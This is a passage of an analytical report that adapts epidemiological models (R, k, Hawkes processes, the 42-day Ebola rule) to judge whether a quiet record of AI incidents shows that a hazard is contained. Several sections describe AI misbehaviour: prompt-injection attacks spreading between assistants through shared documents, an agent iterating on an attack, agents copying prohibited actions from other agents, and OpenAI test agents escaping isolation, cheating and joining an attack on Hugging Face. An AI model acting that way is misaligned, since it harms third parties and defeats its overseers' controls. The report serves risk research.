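Wick's argument could explain almost any course MERS took. The quiet of 2013 was the period before the outbreak took off, the spike was the take-off, and a lull afterwards would have been a pause before something worse. A dangerous disease can go quiet at any time by chance, so a single lull is only weak evidence against the theory. But the theory's ability to explain a lull is no evidence that the disease is dangerous, because containment would explain the lull at least as well.

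Wick recognized this risk in the 2013 paper, which describes an "Etch-a-Sketch Trap" in which a flexible model can be made to explain anything. The paper recommends making predictions, because we can learn even from a failed one. Part III warns of the opposite mistake, "explanatory hubris", in which people find a special cause for each shocking event and assume that it will not happen again. WHO's committee could have been accused of this mistake in 2014. The later record supports the committee's conclusion, but in May 2014 the lack of evidence for sustained spread supported that conclusion less strongly than it may have seemed to.

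The number of introductions helps test whether MERS is contained, because each one is another chance for the disease to take off. In Part III's example, with an R0 of 1.4, about 99.1% of introductions die out. Saudi Arabia had recorded 75 introductions by the end of 2013, and the chance that all 75 would die out at that rate is 0.991^75, or about 51%. The quiet record of 2013 was therefore only about twice as likely if MERS was contained as it was if Wick's later model was right. By April 2026 there had been 1,227 introductions, and the chance that all of them would die out at the same rate is about 1 in 66,000.

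This calculation is rough. Some primary cases may have caught MERS from someone nobody identified, and if only half were true introductions, the chance rises to about 1 in 250. Wick's 99.1% came from 1,000 simulated chains, and if the true figure were 99.4%, the chance would be about 1 in 1,600. On any of these assumptions, a constant R0 of 1.4 is very hard to reconcile with the record.

Smaller values of R0 are harder to exclude. If R0 were 1.1 and spread were as uneven as in Wick's example, all 1,227 introductions would die out about one time in five. The record is also consistent with an R that was above one in early 2014 and fell when hospitals improved their precautions. In that case, Wick's forecast would still be wrong about the years that followed, but the error would be excusable because the forecast assumed that nothing else would change.

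### The evidence that separated the explanations

Contact tracing gives the most direct evidence, because it shows whether each case led to others. Two men in Qatar had confirmed MERS in August 2026, the country's first cases since 2022. The count alone cannot show whether one infected the other, but WHO's notice, reproduced in Avian Flu Diary's *WHO DON* (2026), reports that the men had worked with camels on geographically separate farms and that investigators found no link between them. One had been in hospital for 11 days before doctors confirmed the diagnosis. Health workers tested and monitored 99 contacts of the two men, and none was infected.

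The Qatari investigation is good evidence that these were two separate introductions, but very weak evidence about R, since most MERS patients infect nobody even in Wick's most alarming model. Evidence about R builds up only over many thorough investigations. *State of Knowledge and Data Gaps of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus* notes that in 2013 some countries followed contacts much more closely than others.

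Cluster sizes show how unevenly the disease spreads. In 2013, the cluster of 24 cases gave a sign of superspreading that the total number of cases didn't. But the sizes of clusters that died out always fit two values of R, so they need to be interpreted alongside the number of introductions.

Evidence about the animal source helps establish that number. *Impact of Comorbidity on Fatality Rate of Patients* cites differences in virus genomes between clusters as evidence of repeated introductions from animals. One long chain of human infections would have produced more closely related viruses. But the source of many individual infections remains unknown. Saudi Arabia reported eight cases between January and early October 2026, and Avian Flu Diary notes that six of the patients had no known contact with camels or camel products.

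The recent decline is also only partly understood. In *Human MERS-CoV cases are falling but pose an ongoing pandemic threat*, Subissi, Otieno and colleagues (2026) call for more surveillance and research to explain it. According to WHO's *Middle East respiratory syndrome*, a global summary of the situation in January 2026, Saudi Arabia has tested only symptomatic contacts of MERS patients since May 2018. The Saudi record shows no secondary cases from 2021 to 2023, but under that policy it would have missed contacts who were infected without symptoms.

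## Which AI hazards spread from one incident to another

Wick overestimated how far MERS would spread, but nobody doubted that one patient could infect another. For many AI hazards, it is uncertain whether one incident can cause another. A quiet record can be a kindling period only if it can.

Wick's calculation of the wait depends on four assumptions:

- Incidents cause further incidents.
- Spread is very uneven, so a few incidents cause most of it.
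- Introductions are independent of one another, and each has the same chance of taking off.
- R, k and the rate of introductions stay fixed during the quiet period.

The first assumption is essential, while the others affect how long the quiet lasts and what we can infer from it. At the same R, more even spread shortens the wait for an outbreak. If introductions share a cause, we may learn little more from a hundred of them than from one. If R rises during the quiet period, chance explains at most part of the delay.

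### Four kinds of hazard

Insurers face a similar problem in classifying computer failures and attacks. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) divides cyber risks into three types. Idiosyncratic risks affect one company independently of others. Systematic risks come from a weakness that many companies share. Systemic risks arise when problems spread between companies, or when attackers and defenders respond to each other.

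Separating contagion from strategic behavior makes a quiet record easier to judge, because a contagious hazard can keep the same R for years, while an opponent who adapts is always looking for a way to do more harm. An AI hazard can have either property, both or neither, which gives four kinds. Extending the insurers' scheme to AI is an inference, and so is the last column of the table.

| Kind of hazard | AI example | Suitable model | What a long quiet record suggests |
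|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | A self-driving car hits a cyclist | Poisson process | The failure rate is low |
| Spreading hazards | One AI agent passes harmful instructions to another | Branching or Hawkes process | R is below one, or no chain has taken off yet |
| Shared flaws | An update changes a chatbot's behavior for every user | Cox process | Nothing has triggered a flaw yet |
| Adaptive harm | Fraudsters look for ways around a filter | Game theory | The safeguards stop the methods tried so far |

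A Poisson process describes events that do not influence one another, though their rate may vary over time. It suits independent failures such as most collisions.

A shared flaw can produce many incidents at once without any spread between them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites this as an example of a system fault that can cause a whole class of incidents. It also cites a May 2025 change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok, which then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In both cases, many users encountered the same fault independently at about the same time.

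A Cox process, which is a Poisson process with a random rate, is the suitable model here. The rate can stay near zero for years and then jump without any small clusters of incidents first. Millions of uneventful conversations are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because they provide no evidence about a trigger that none of them contained.

Where people or systems adapt to safeguards, the rate of harm depends on what they have learned so far. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that pass between AI assistants, an AI agent under human supervision kept revising an attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. After about 570 trials, the attack spread from one assistant to another roughly 10% of the time. The success rate then stayed near zero for some 1,500 more trials before climbing past the researchers' 50% target. The search took 4,002 trials and cost $199 in fees for the target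 model. During the long quiet stretch, the attacker had not yet found a good method, so the low success rate was not evidence that Luna could resist one.

Wick's argument applies directly only to hazards that spread from one incident to another. A hazard could plausibly spread in at least three ways: people copy a method of misuse, AI agents pass instructions to one another, or developers reuse a compromised software component. The third can be hard to classify. If a thousand companies install a bad component from one source, they share a flaw, but the hazard spreads only if their own products go on to compromise others.

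### Measured spread between AI assistants

The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* are the closest thing to an epidemiological estimate for AI. The researchers created groups of 30 simulated people, each with an AI assistant that read and wrote documents on request. The assistants could not contact one another directly. Three documents in each group contained planted instructions, which an assistant might store in its memory and later copy into documents that other assistants would read. The researchers ran three groups with each of four models, for a total of 12 runs.

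The researchers traced who infected whom from the order in which assistants read documents. R fell as fewer uninfected assistants remained, so the table gives R for assistants infected early in a run. The last column is a new calculation that puts the measured R and k into the general equation for p_e.

| Model | Early R | k | Implied p_e |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | above 1,000 | 0.56 |
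| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 1.18 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.37 | 0.68 |

Spread was uneven for most of the models. Across all runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the top 20% caused 69% of the traceable infections. But spread was less uneven than in Wick's main example, where p_e is about 0.9. With the models' values, a hazard would need only two to four introductions on average before one took off, so chance alone would not keep it quiet for long unless introductions were rare.

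These estimates of R are rough because each rests on only 19 to 30 early infections, and a single assistant that infected 19 others raised the estimate for Kimi-K2.6. The researchers had tuned the attack to each model beforehand, so R reflects a practiced attack rather than ordinary use. A group of 30 is also too small for a superspreading event on the scale of Amoy Gardens. The three assistants that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their run, so a document read by thousands of assistants could make spread much more uneven than it was here.

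The simulations also showed that infected documents can cause new infections after a delay, which the branching process leaves out. In one run, a chain of infections stopped for 23 time steps, more than a third of the run, and then infected five more assistants through documents that had stayed in circulation. In another run, the first assistant to read a planted document did not become infected, but three others read the same document later. They and the assistants downstream of them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. A chain of this kind may look extinct until someone opens an infected file, so a quiet record is less reassuring than it would be for a disease that needs a living host.

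Much higher values of R come from projections. *AgentWorm* (2026) gives an R0 of 21 to 32 for a self-spreading attack on AI agents. This estimate combines laboratory success rates with the assumptions that each agent has five contacts per cycle and that owners clean up only 5% of infected agents per cycle. If owners cleaned up half of them, the same formula would give about 1.6 to 2.4. *AgentWorm* concludes that any R0 above one guarantees an exponential outbreak. That is true of its equations, but they track averages and so leave out variance and early extinction. A chain that begins with one agent can die out by chance even when R0 is above one.

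R depends partly on how many other agents each misbehaving agent reaches and partly on how many of those adopt the harmful behavior. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured adoption in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. In 20 test scenarios, four AI systems took prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of tasks when they took over half-finished work in which another model had already begun to misbehave. The second rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers directly asked for the same harm.

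If these results hold more widely, harmful behavior may rarely start by itself but pass easily between agents. That combination could produce a long quiet record followed by a fast outbreak. But a system that does no harm in 20 tasks could still have a true rate of harm as high as about 14%, so we don't know how rarely harmful behavior starts by itself. Wu and colleagues also arranged every handover themselves and say their tests do not demonstrate a self-sustaining chain.

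### The outbreak among OpenAI's agents

The best evidence of spread outside a simulation comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages in a software repository that they all used. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that 53 agents had posted on the main message board within three hours of the first message, and 76 within six hours. About 1,200 eventually took part, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

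The agents' transcripts show them finding the board, reading it and taking up the work, so some agents did influence what others did. Influence was uneven. One agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to that agent.

The other two assumptions fail. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, and many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, so their decisions to cheat were not independent introductions. OpenAI also launched new batches of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of these joined the board. The growth in participants therefore can't be used to calculate R. Wu and colleagues add that common inputs or independent discovery might explain how so many agents came to the same board.

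The sequence of events looks a lot like kindling, but the parameters did not stay fixed. In his timeline, the software developer Simon Willison dates the first notes between agents to May. On June 11, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model that had access to the same repository. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and that staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI cleared the message board and patched the weakness agents had been exploiting. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. The much larger outbreak began on July 8.

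It would have been wrong to conclude from the small early clusters that the hazard was contained. But a more persistent model and a very large new test explain the outbreak better than chance does. Chance may still have played some part, because agents had set up a different board about five hours before the main one, and it attracted far less activity. The agents came from the same tests, but the two boards worked differently, which may also explain the gap in activity.

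An incident database might well record the whole episode as one incident. If so, none of the spread between agents would appear in the count.

### Copying on social networks and among people

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows how agents respond to one another in mostly ordinary activity. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analyzed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* and found that most posts faded within hours, while a few drew huge discussions. *MoltGraph* (2026) similarly found that a small group of agents repeatedly set off much of the later activity.

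Attention can be uneven without long chains of replies forming. On Moltbook, discussions became wider as they grew, but hardly any deeper. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically had three steps, whatever the total number of comments. If the discussions had behaved like a branching process with an R of one, depth would have grown with the square root of their size. Most of the agents were responding to the original post, which is closer to one source reaching many readers than to a disease passing from person to person. However, the analysis of depth left out discussions with 100 or more comments, which contain about 62% of all comments.

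There is less evidence about people copying one another's misuse. Abraham and colleagues note that users of the code-sharing site GitHub copied deepfake tools thousands of times before anyone could control the tools. Each copy could lead to many incidents or none, and incident records rarely show which copy someone used or where they got the idea.

Nobody appears to have estimated R or k from real AI incidents, so the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* seem to be the best available source for both.

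### Testing for spread with Hawkes models

Dated incidents can provide some evidence of spread even when nobody knows which incident caused which. In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, write the rate of events at time t as

rate(t) = λ + Σ μ(t − T_i)

where λ is the background rate, the T_i are the times of earlier events, and μ describes how much an event raises the rate after a given delay. Background events are the introductions. The total area under the curve μ, called the branching ratio, plays the part of R. An analyst can test for spread by checking whether the model predicts the timing of incidents better with μ than without it.

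Two hazards can both average 12 incidents a year even if one doesn't spread and the other has an R of 0.75. In a basic Hawkes process, the variance of the yearly count is roughly the mean divided by (1 − R)², if chains finish well within a year. The standard deviation is then about 3.5 for the hazard that doesn't spread and about 14 for the one that does. Several years with totals close to 12 would therefore be good evidence against an R of 0.75. Several years with totals near zero would not be, because there would be too few incidents to show whether they cluster.

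A shared flaw can produce a cluster of incidents even if none of them causes another, so clustering doesn't prove that a hazard spreads. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) separates the two effects for cyberattacks by letting newly discovered software vulnerabilities raise the attack rate independently of earlier attacks. For AI incidents, the equivalent outside events might be model releases. News coverage would need similar treatment, because one prominent incident can lead journalists to look for others, and the extra reports could look like spreading harm in a Hawkes model.

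The basic model also assumes that the number of further events each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution, which rules out superspreading of the kind in Wick's model. Extended versions can let some events have a larger effect than others. Records may give only the week or month of an incident. *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes* (2023) adapts the method to incidents grouped into time intervals.

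Research on mass shootings shows how hard the test is with few events. Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, analyzed 200 shootings from 1966 to 2024 to see whether an attacker's death or survival influenced later ones. They estimated that each shooting whose attacker survived triggered an average of 0.34 shootings in which the attacker died at the scene (95% interval 0.09 to 0.81). Their method allowed only values between 0 and 1, so a test for uncontained spread would have to allow values above 1.

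Diouane and Silver also describe an unresolved dispute. An earlier study had found that shootings were contagious for about two weeks, but other researchers reanalyzed the same data and found no contagion. A defender of the original result attributed the different results to whether the analysts had used exact dates or grouped them.

No one seems to have published a Hawkes analysis of AI incident records. Many AI hazards have fewer recorded incidents than the 200 shootings, so the first such analyses will probably have wide intervals too.

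### The deepfake surge

Abraham and colleagues examined 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, a record that resembles a kindling period. To separate changes in risk from changes in publicity and use, they predicted each month's incident count from a time trend, the number of Google searches for "deepfake" and an index of tool availability. They then looked for lasting shifts in the gap between the actual and predicted counts.

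For five years, the database gained only 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month. The rate rose in March 2022 and averaged 6.5 a month over the remaining 43 months.

Abraham and colleagues link the break to Roop and FaceFusion, tools that swap faces in video. Better tools let many people make deepfakes independently, so the number of incidents can rise even if none of them causes another. The adjusted level also rose in a step and then stayed fairly flat, while a chain with an R above one would be expected to keep growing for a time. A changed parameter therefore explains the break better than chance does. The data do not show which incidents inspired others, though, so some copying may have contributed.

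The date of the break is less certain than the break itself. In other versions of the analysis it falls in September 2021, February 2022 or January 2023. An appendix to the study describes Roop as the tool that triggered a "2023 viral explosion", which is too late to explain a shift in March 2022. January 2023 fits that account better and matches the surge in the unadjusted counts.

The measure of exposure is also weak. Abraham and colleagues used GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, for eight deepfake and voice-cloning projects. They halved the weight of each star every two years because tools become obsolete. Stars don't measure how many fakes people made, and the index leaves out commercial apps. It does include Roop and FaceFusion, so adjusting for exposure should already have removed some of the effect of their release, which makes it odd to credit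 those tools with the remaining shift.

The weakness matters most for the latest figures. From February to September 2025 the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest average of any period in the study, but the adjusted risk fell back to near its long-run average because the index also grew. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes became less risky for a given amount of use or the index grew faster than the number of incidents.

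## How public health decides that an outbreak is over

Health agencies often have to decide whether a period without reported cases means that an outbreak has ended. Their best-known rule is for Ebola, which spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick or have died. WHO declares an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case.

### The 42-day rule

The incubation period is the time between infection and the first symptoms. WHO takes the longest incubation period for Ebola to be 21 days, and the rule doubles it to 42. The count starts when the last patient tests negative for the second time or is safely buried, because until then the patient could still infect someone. Anyone infected just before then should fall ill within 21 days. If investigators miss that person, they may still detect the chain of transmission when the next generation falls ill. Plank, Hart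 and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities*, describe the rationale as the belief that investigators are unlikely to miss two generations in a row.

Doubling the maximum incubation period, which gives 42 days for Ebola, is a rule of thumb. Someone who fell ill on day 21 might infect another person a week later, and that person's symptoms might not appear until day 49. But the serial interval, the time between a patient's first symptoms and those of a person they infect, averages about 15 days for Ebola, so two generations of infection usually fit within 42 days.

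According to WHO's *Are the Ebola outbreaks in Nigeria and Senegal over?* (2014), the 42 days count only if the country actively looks for cases throughout and has good diagnostic capacity, since some chains of transmission would otherwise stay hidden.

Some rules for declaring an outbreak over allow cases to continue. *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (Djaafara, Imai and colleagues, 2020) lists criteria from past outbreaks. For meningitis in Nigeria in 2017, the weekly count had to stay below an alert threshold for eight weeks. For listeriosis in South Africa, the outbreak strain had to be absent for three months and total cases had to return to their earlier level. These examples are closer to the situation of a regulator whose AI incident count is flat but above zero.

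### What silence shows about a single case

Waiting a fixed number of days ignores how much a disease spreads and how unevenly. A more precise calculation starts with one infected person who has infected nobody so far. Let F be the share of that person's chances to infect others that is already past. In practice, epidemiologists define F as the share of any resulting cases that should have shown symptoms by now, because nobody can see an infection that is still incubating.

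Suppose each person has their own average number of infections, ν, and that ν varies between people according to a gamma distribution with mean R and shape k. This produces the negative binomial distribution. The chance that a person infects nobody during the share F is e^(−νF), which averages (1 + RF/k)^(−k) across everyone. The chance that a person never infects anybody averages (1 + R/k)^(−k). Dividing the second by the first gives

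chance that a case who has infected nobody so far never will = ((1 + RF/k) / (1 + R/k))^k

If spread is even, this becomes e^(−R(1−F)). The table shows the results for an R of 1.5.

| Share of opportunity past (F) | Even spread | k = 1 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.995 |

When k is 0.1, about three quarters of cases infect nobody, and a superspreader would probably have infected someone by the time 80% of the opportunity to transmit had passed. A case that has infected nobody by then is therefore very likely to infect nobody afterwards. When spread is even, all cases are equally infectious, so having infected nobody so far doesn't lower the number of infections expected later. Such a case would still cause an average of 0.3 infections in the last fifth of the opportunity, compared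 with about 0.02 when k is 0.1.

Bradbury, Hart and colleagues (2023), in *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data*, derive a general version for a case who has already infected *a* people. The only change is that the exponent *k* becomes *k* + *a*. With an *R* of 1.5, a *k* of 0.1 and an *F* of 0.8, the chance of no further infections is 98% for a case who has infected nobody, 80% for one who has infected one person and 35% for one who has infected five. Someone known to have infected five people is probably a superspreader and may well infect more. Multiplying the results for all known cases gives the probability that the outbreak is over.

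### Ending a chain and preventing the next one

The calculation behind the 98% in the table assumes an R of 1.5, so we can be almost certain that a chain has ended even when R is well above one. A claim of containment is a claim about R, and it has to cover what happens after the next introduction.

When spread is uneven, a quiet period is stronger evidence that existing chains have ended but weaker evidence about what the next introduction will do. Evidence about the next introduction comes from how many earlier ones died out. If R is 1.5 and spread is very uneven (k = 0.1), ten introductions all die out about half the time. If spread is even, the chance is about 1 in 6,000, so ten faded clusters would nearly rule out an R of 1.5. Any single introduction is less likely to take off when spread is uneven, but Plank and colleagues warn that an outbreak that does survive can grow very quickly,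 so officials may want more certainty before they relax.

Uganda's 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, shows the difference. Of the country's 20 confirmed cases, 15 came from the neighboring Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and five were infected locally. WHO's *Uganda begins countdown to end of Ebola outbreak* (2026) announced the start of the 42-day count in mid-July, when the last patient left care, and warned that a new imported case would restart it.

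New Vision's *Uganda is officially Ebola free* (2026) reports that Uganda's health minister declared the country free of Ebola on July 28, exactly 42 days after the last Ugandan patient had gone home. The minister argued that the 42-day policy came from outbreaks with less complete information. This time, investigators had linked every confirmed case to another case or to a known source, and every identified contact had completed 21 days of quarantine without further spread. This argument is an informal version of the contact-tracing calculation and is reasonable for existing chains of transmission. WHO kept to its schedule and declared the outbreak over on August 27.

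Both declarations gave little information about the risk of new arrivals. By October 20, the DRC had 9,704 confirmed cases, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Earlier that month, Kenya had found its first case, in someone who had traveled from the DRC through Uganda, and eight of that person's contacts also became cases. Nigeria then confirmed a case in a woman who had arrived from Uganda. Xinhua's *Uganda says no active Ebola cases reported after Nigerian patient's transit* (2026) reports that she had also visited the eastern DRC and that investigators did not yet know where she caught the virus. Uganda still reported no active cases, so the August declaration may have been correct about the chains of transmission it covered.

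### How long it takes to be 95% confident

Djaafara and colleagues tested the 42-day rule on simulated Ebola outbreaks that grew for 90 days, stayed level for 40 and then declined. They continued each simulation after the last detected case, allowed for undetected ones, and counted how often more cases appeared. In most scenarios, confidence that the outbreak was over was below 46% after 42 days.

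With even spread and an R of 0.6 during the decline, it took about 107 days from the last detected patient's first symptoms to be 95% confident that the outbreak was over. If perfect isolation had stopped all earlier cases from infecting anyone, it took about 72 days. These waits were about the same at every reporting rate the researchers tried. But when the count started at the patient's recovery or death, as WHO's does, poor reporting lengthened the wait. This effect was strongest when the last patient had been ill for a long time, because more undetected cases could have occurred during the illness.

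More uneven spread shortened the wait in these simulations, which covered values of k from 0.52 down to 0.03. A higher R lengthened it, and using the wrong R gave badly wrong answers. Djaafara and colleagues therefore hesitated to recommend one waiting time for all outbreaks. As a compromise, they proposed a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last patient first developed symptoms, followed by 90 days of intensive surveillance.

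The West African epidemic of 2013–2016 gives some support for the longer watch. Flare-ups occurred 51, 68, 78 and 80 days after officials had declared outbreaks over. WHO first declared Liberia free of transmission in May 2015, but its *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia* (2016) records two reintroductions by November 2015. Some survivors can pass the virus on sexually months after they recover. The simulations left out this route, and an incubation period does not cover it.

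Studies of particular outbreaks give the 42-day rule more support. Bradbury and colleagues examined an outbreak of eight cases in Likati, in the DRC, in 2017. They compared their contact-tracing method with an older one, by Nishiura and colleagues, that uses only the dates of cases. They assumed an R of 0.95 and a k of 0.18. The estimated probability that the outbreak was over passed 99% on June 22 with the contact-tracing method and on June 28 with the older one. When the outbreak was officially declared over on July 2, the two estimates were 99.8% and 99.5%.

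The results differ from those of Djaafara and colleagues partly because the Likati outbreak was small and investigators had traced its cases carefully. The simulated outbreaks had grown for three months, and many more undetected cases could have been infecting people.

But contact tracing can also give too much confidence early in an outbreak. Three weeks after the first Likati patient fell ill, no second case had appeared, and the contact-tracing method put the chance that the outbreak was over at 96%, compared with 87% for the older method. Six more people fell ill by May 2. In a 2004 outbreak of Nipah virus in Bangladesh, which had 36 cases, the contact-tracing method put the chance that the outbreak was over at 98% just before the second case.

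Bradbury and colleagues suggest that these may have been unlikely events or that their assumed values of R and k were wrong. Unrecorded cases are another possibility. Selection also plays a part, because researchers study outbreaks that grew and rarely write up a single case who infects nobody. A few outbreaks that continued despite a 4% or 2% chance of doing so therefore do not prove the method wrong.

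### Allowing for late and missing reports

Two studies from 2025 examined the 2018 Ebola outbreak in Équateur Province, DRC. The outbreak had 54 recorded cases, and the response team left on July 24, after the standard 42 days. Both studies estimated the risk of further cases if R returned to between 2 and 3, its level before the team arrived.

Ogi-Gittins, Polonsky and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak*, estimated how many cases the weekly counts could have missed. They treated the timing of each missed case as dependent on all other cases, recorded or not. If every case was recorded, the risk of further cases fell below 5% on July 23. That date moved to August 6 if 80% of cases were recorded, and to August 27 if only half were.

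Plank and colleagues also allowed for the delay between infection and reporting. They tried reporting rates of 80% to 100% and reached 95% confidence between July 22 and July 30. An earlier method they cite gave dates from July 9 to July 21. Estimates for one well-studied outbreak therefore span seven weeks, mostly because of different assumptions about unseen cases.

Missing reports mattered less in New Zealand's first COVID-19 outbreak, in 2020. Assuming even spread, Plank and colleagues found 95% confidence that the outbreak was over by June 6 if 40% of infections had been detected, and by June 1 if all had. The government declared the virus eliminated on June 8. The delay from missing reports may have been shorter partly because a generation of COVID-19 takes about five days, a third as long as one of Ebola.

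Longer reporting delays made the date two to four days earlier. The outbreak was already shrinking fast, so if the last reported cases reflected older infections, it had had more time to shrink since then. This would not hold for an outbreak that was growing unseen.

These studies also show that "over" can have several meanings. Let M be the expected number of people whom current cases will still infect directly. Plank and colleagues use two probabilities that, in the notation used here, are

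chance of no further infections = e^(−M)

chance that no existing chain takes off = e^(−qM)

If M is 0.5, the probability of no further cases is 61%. If R is also 1.5 and k is 0.1, q is about 0.068 and the probability of no large outbreak is 97%. A health ministry that wants to disband its response team may need to use the first probability, while one that can handle a few more cases may accept the second. Both calculations assume that no new infections arrive from outside, so neither can support a claim of containment.

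### Toronto in 2003

The SARS epidemic showed the danger of relying on known cases. Toronto had the largest outbreak outside Asia, and most patients caught the virus in health care settings. Strict precautions seemed to stop it, and by late April 2003 doctors were no longer finding new cases. On May 14, WHO removed Toronto from its list of places with recent local transmission. By then, 20 days had passed since the last known case was isolated, which was twice the longest incubation period WHO assumed for SARS. Ontario ended its state of emergency on May 17, and hospitals relaxed their precautions.

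Within days, investigators were looking into a cluster of illness at a rehabilitation hospital. They traced it to North York General Hospital, where SARS had continued to spread among patients without anyone recognizing it. Doctors had attributed some of these patients' pneumonia to other causes. After the hospital relaxed its precautions, the virus spread more widely among staff, patients and visitors, and Toronto had a second wave.

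Waiting for two incubation periods had not been enough, because transmission had never stopped. The end-of-outbreak formula would also have wrongly indicated that the outbreak was over if officials had entered only the known cases. Relaxing the precautions then probably raised R while the virus was still present. Officials needed a thorough investigation of pneumonia among hospital patients, and a longer wait would have helped only if someone had recognized the cases in the meantime.

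### What could replace the incubation period for AI

To apply the same reasoning to AI, we would need to know how long one incident usually takes to cause another. Without that delay, we cannot calculate F or set a counterpart to the 42-day rule. Suppose that a hazard has been quiet for 30 days since its last incident, and that delays follow an exponential distribution. If the average delay is 3 days, F is almost 1, and any further incidents caused by the last one should already have happened. If the average delay is 300 days, F is only about 0.1. With an R of 1.5 and a k of 0.1, the chance that the last incident will cause no others is then 83%, only slightly above the 76% when the silence began.

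A Hawkes model could provide the missing number, F, as the area under the curve μ up to the time since the last incident, divided by the total area. But estimating the curve requires enough linked incidents, and there appears to be no published estimate for AI incidents. The dispute over mass shootings suggests that incident dates alone may not be enough.

The answer would also depend on how the hazard spreads. In July 2026, dozens of OpenAI's test agents joined the message board within hours, so a few quiet days might have been good evidence that a particular chain had ended, but they would not have shown what the next batch of agents would do. When people copy a method of misuse, the delay may have no upper limit, because someone can find old instructions years later. A compromised software component can also sit unused until a company installs it.

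Files and stored memories create a similar problem for AI assistants. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a stalled chain resumed through old documents. These documents are like Ebola survivors who still carry the virus, except that a document can last indefinitely.

Developers may be able to impose a time limit where no natural one exists. If a company deleted every shared document and assistant memory after 30 days, a harmful instruction could survive only by being copied into a new document or memory. Thirty days without any copying would end the chain, provided that no copies existed elsewhere. Thirty days without a reported incident would not be enough, because assistants can copy an instruction without causing visible harm. The company would have to search its files for copies, much as health workers look for Ebola cases during the 42 days. Even if the search showed that the chain had ended,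 the assistants would be just as vulnerable to the next malicious document.

For independent failures and shared flaws, there is no chain to end and no waiting period of this kind to calculate.

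## Calculating how long the quiet record must be

Because there is no incubation period to count from, we have to use probability to calculate how long a quiet record must be, and the calculation depends on whether the hazard spreads. For now, we assume that every incident is recorded and that neither the system nor its use changes.

### Failures that do not spread

For independent failures, the evidence a quiet record provides depends on how much the system was used, not how long the record lasted. A year without incidents proves nothing about a chatbot that nobody talked to during that year.

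Suppose each use causes harm with the same small probability p. The chance of no harm in N uses is (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

After N uses without harm, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. Three million harmless conversations therefore put the rate below about one in a million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications, provided that N is above 30.

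"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were 3/N or higher, a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/N, because that probability also depends on what we believed beforehand.

A short record with no events is still compatible with a high rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses two contrast agents, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent was known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, which is 12 times the old agent's rate. Doctors would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show with 95% confidence that the new agent was no worse.

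Wick compares people reassured by a kindling period to Space Shuttle managers, who felt reassured after each launch without a disaster. Challenger broke apart on the program's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it were consistent with a loss rate of almost 12% per flight.

### Counting the introductions that died out

For a hazard that spreads, the evidence of containment is the number of introductions that have died out. A month without any introductions gives no evidence about spread. It suggests that introductions are rare, but their rarity provides safety only until the next one occurs.

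The chance that n introductions all die out is p_e^n, or 1 under containment. For the record to be at least 20 times likelier under containment, p_e^n has to be 0.05 or less, so

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(p_e)

When the take-off probability q is small, this is about 3/q. The formula is the rule of three again, with introductions in place of uses and take-offs in place of failures.

| R we want to rule out | Introductions needed, even spread | Introductions needed, k = 0.1 |
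|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2 | 26 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 43 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 176 |
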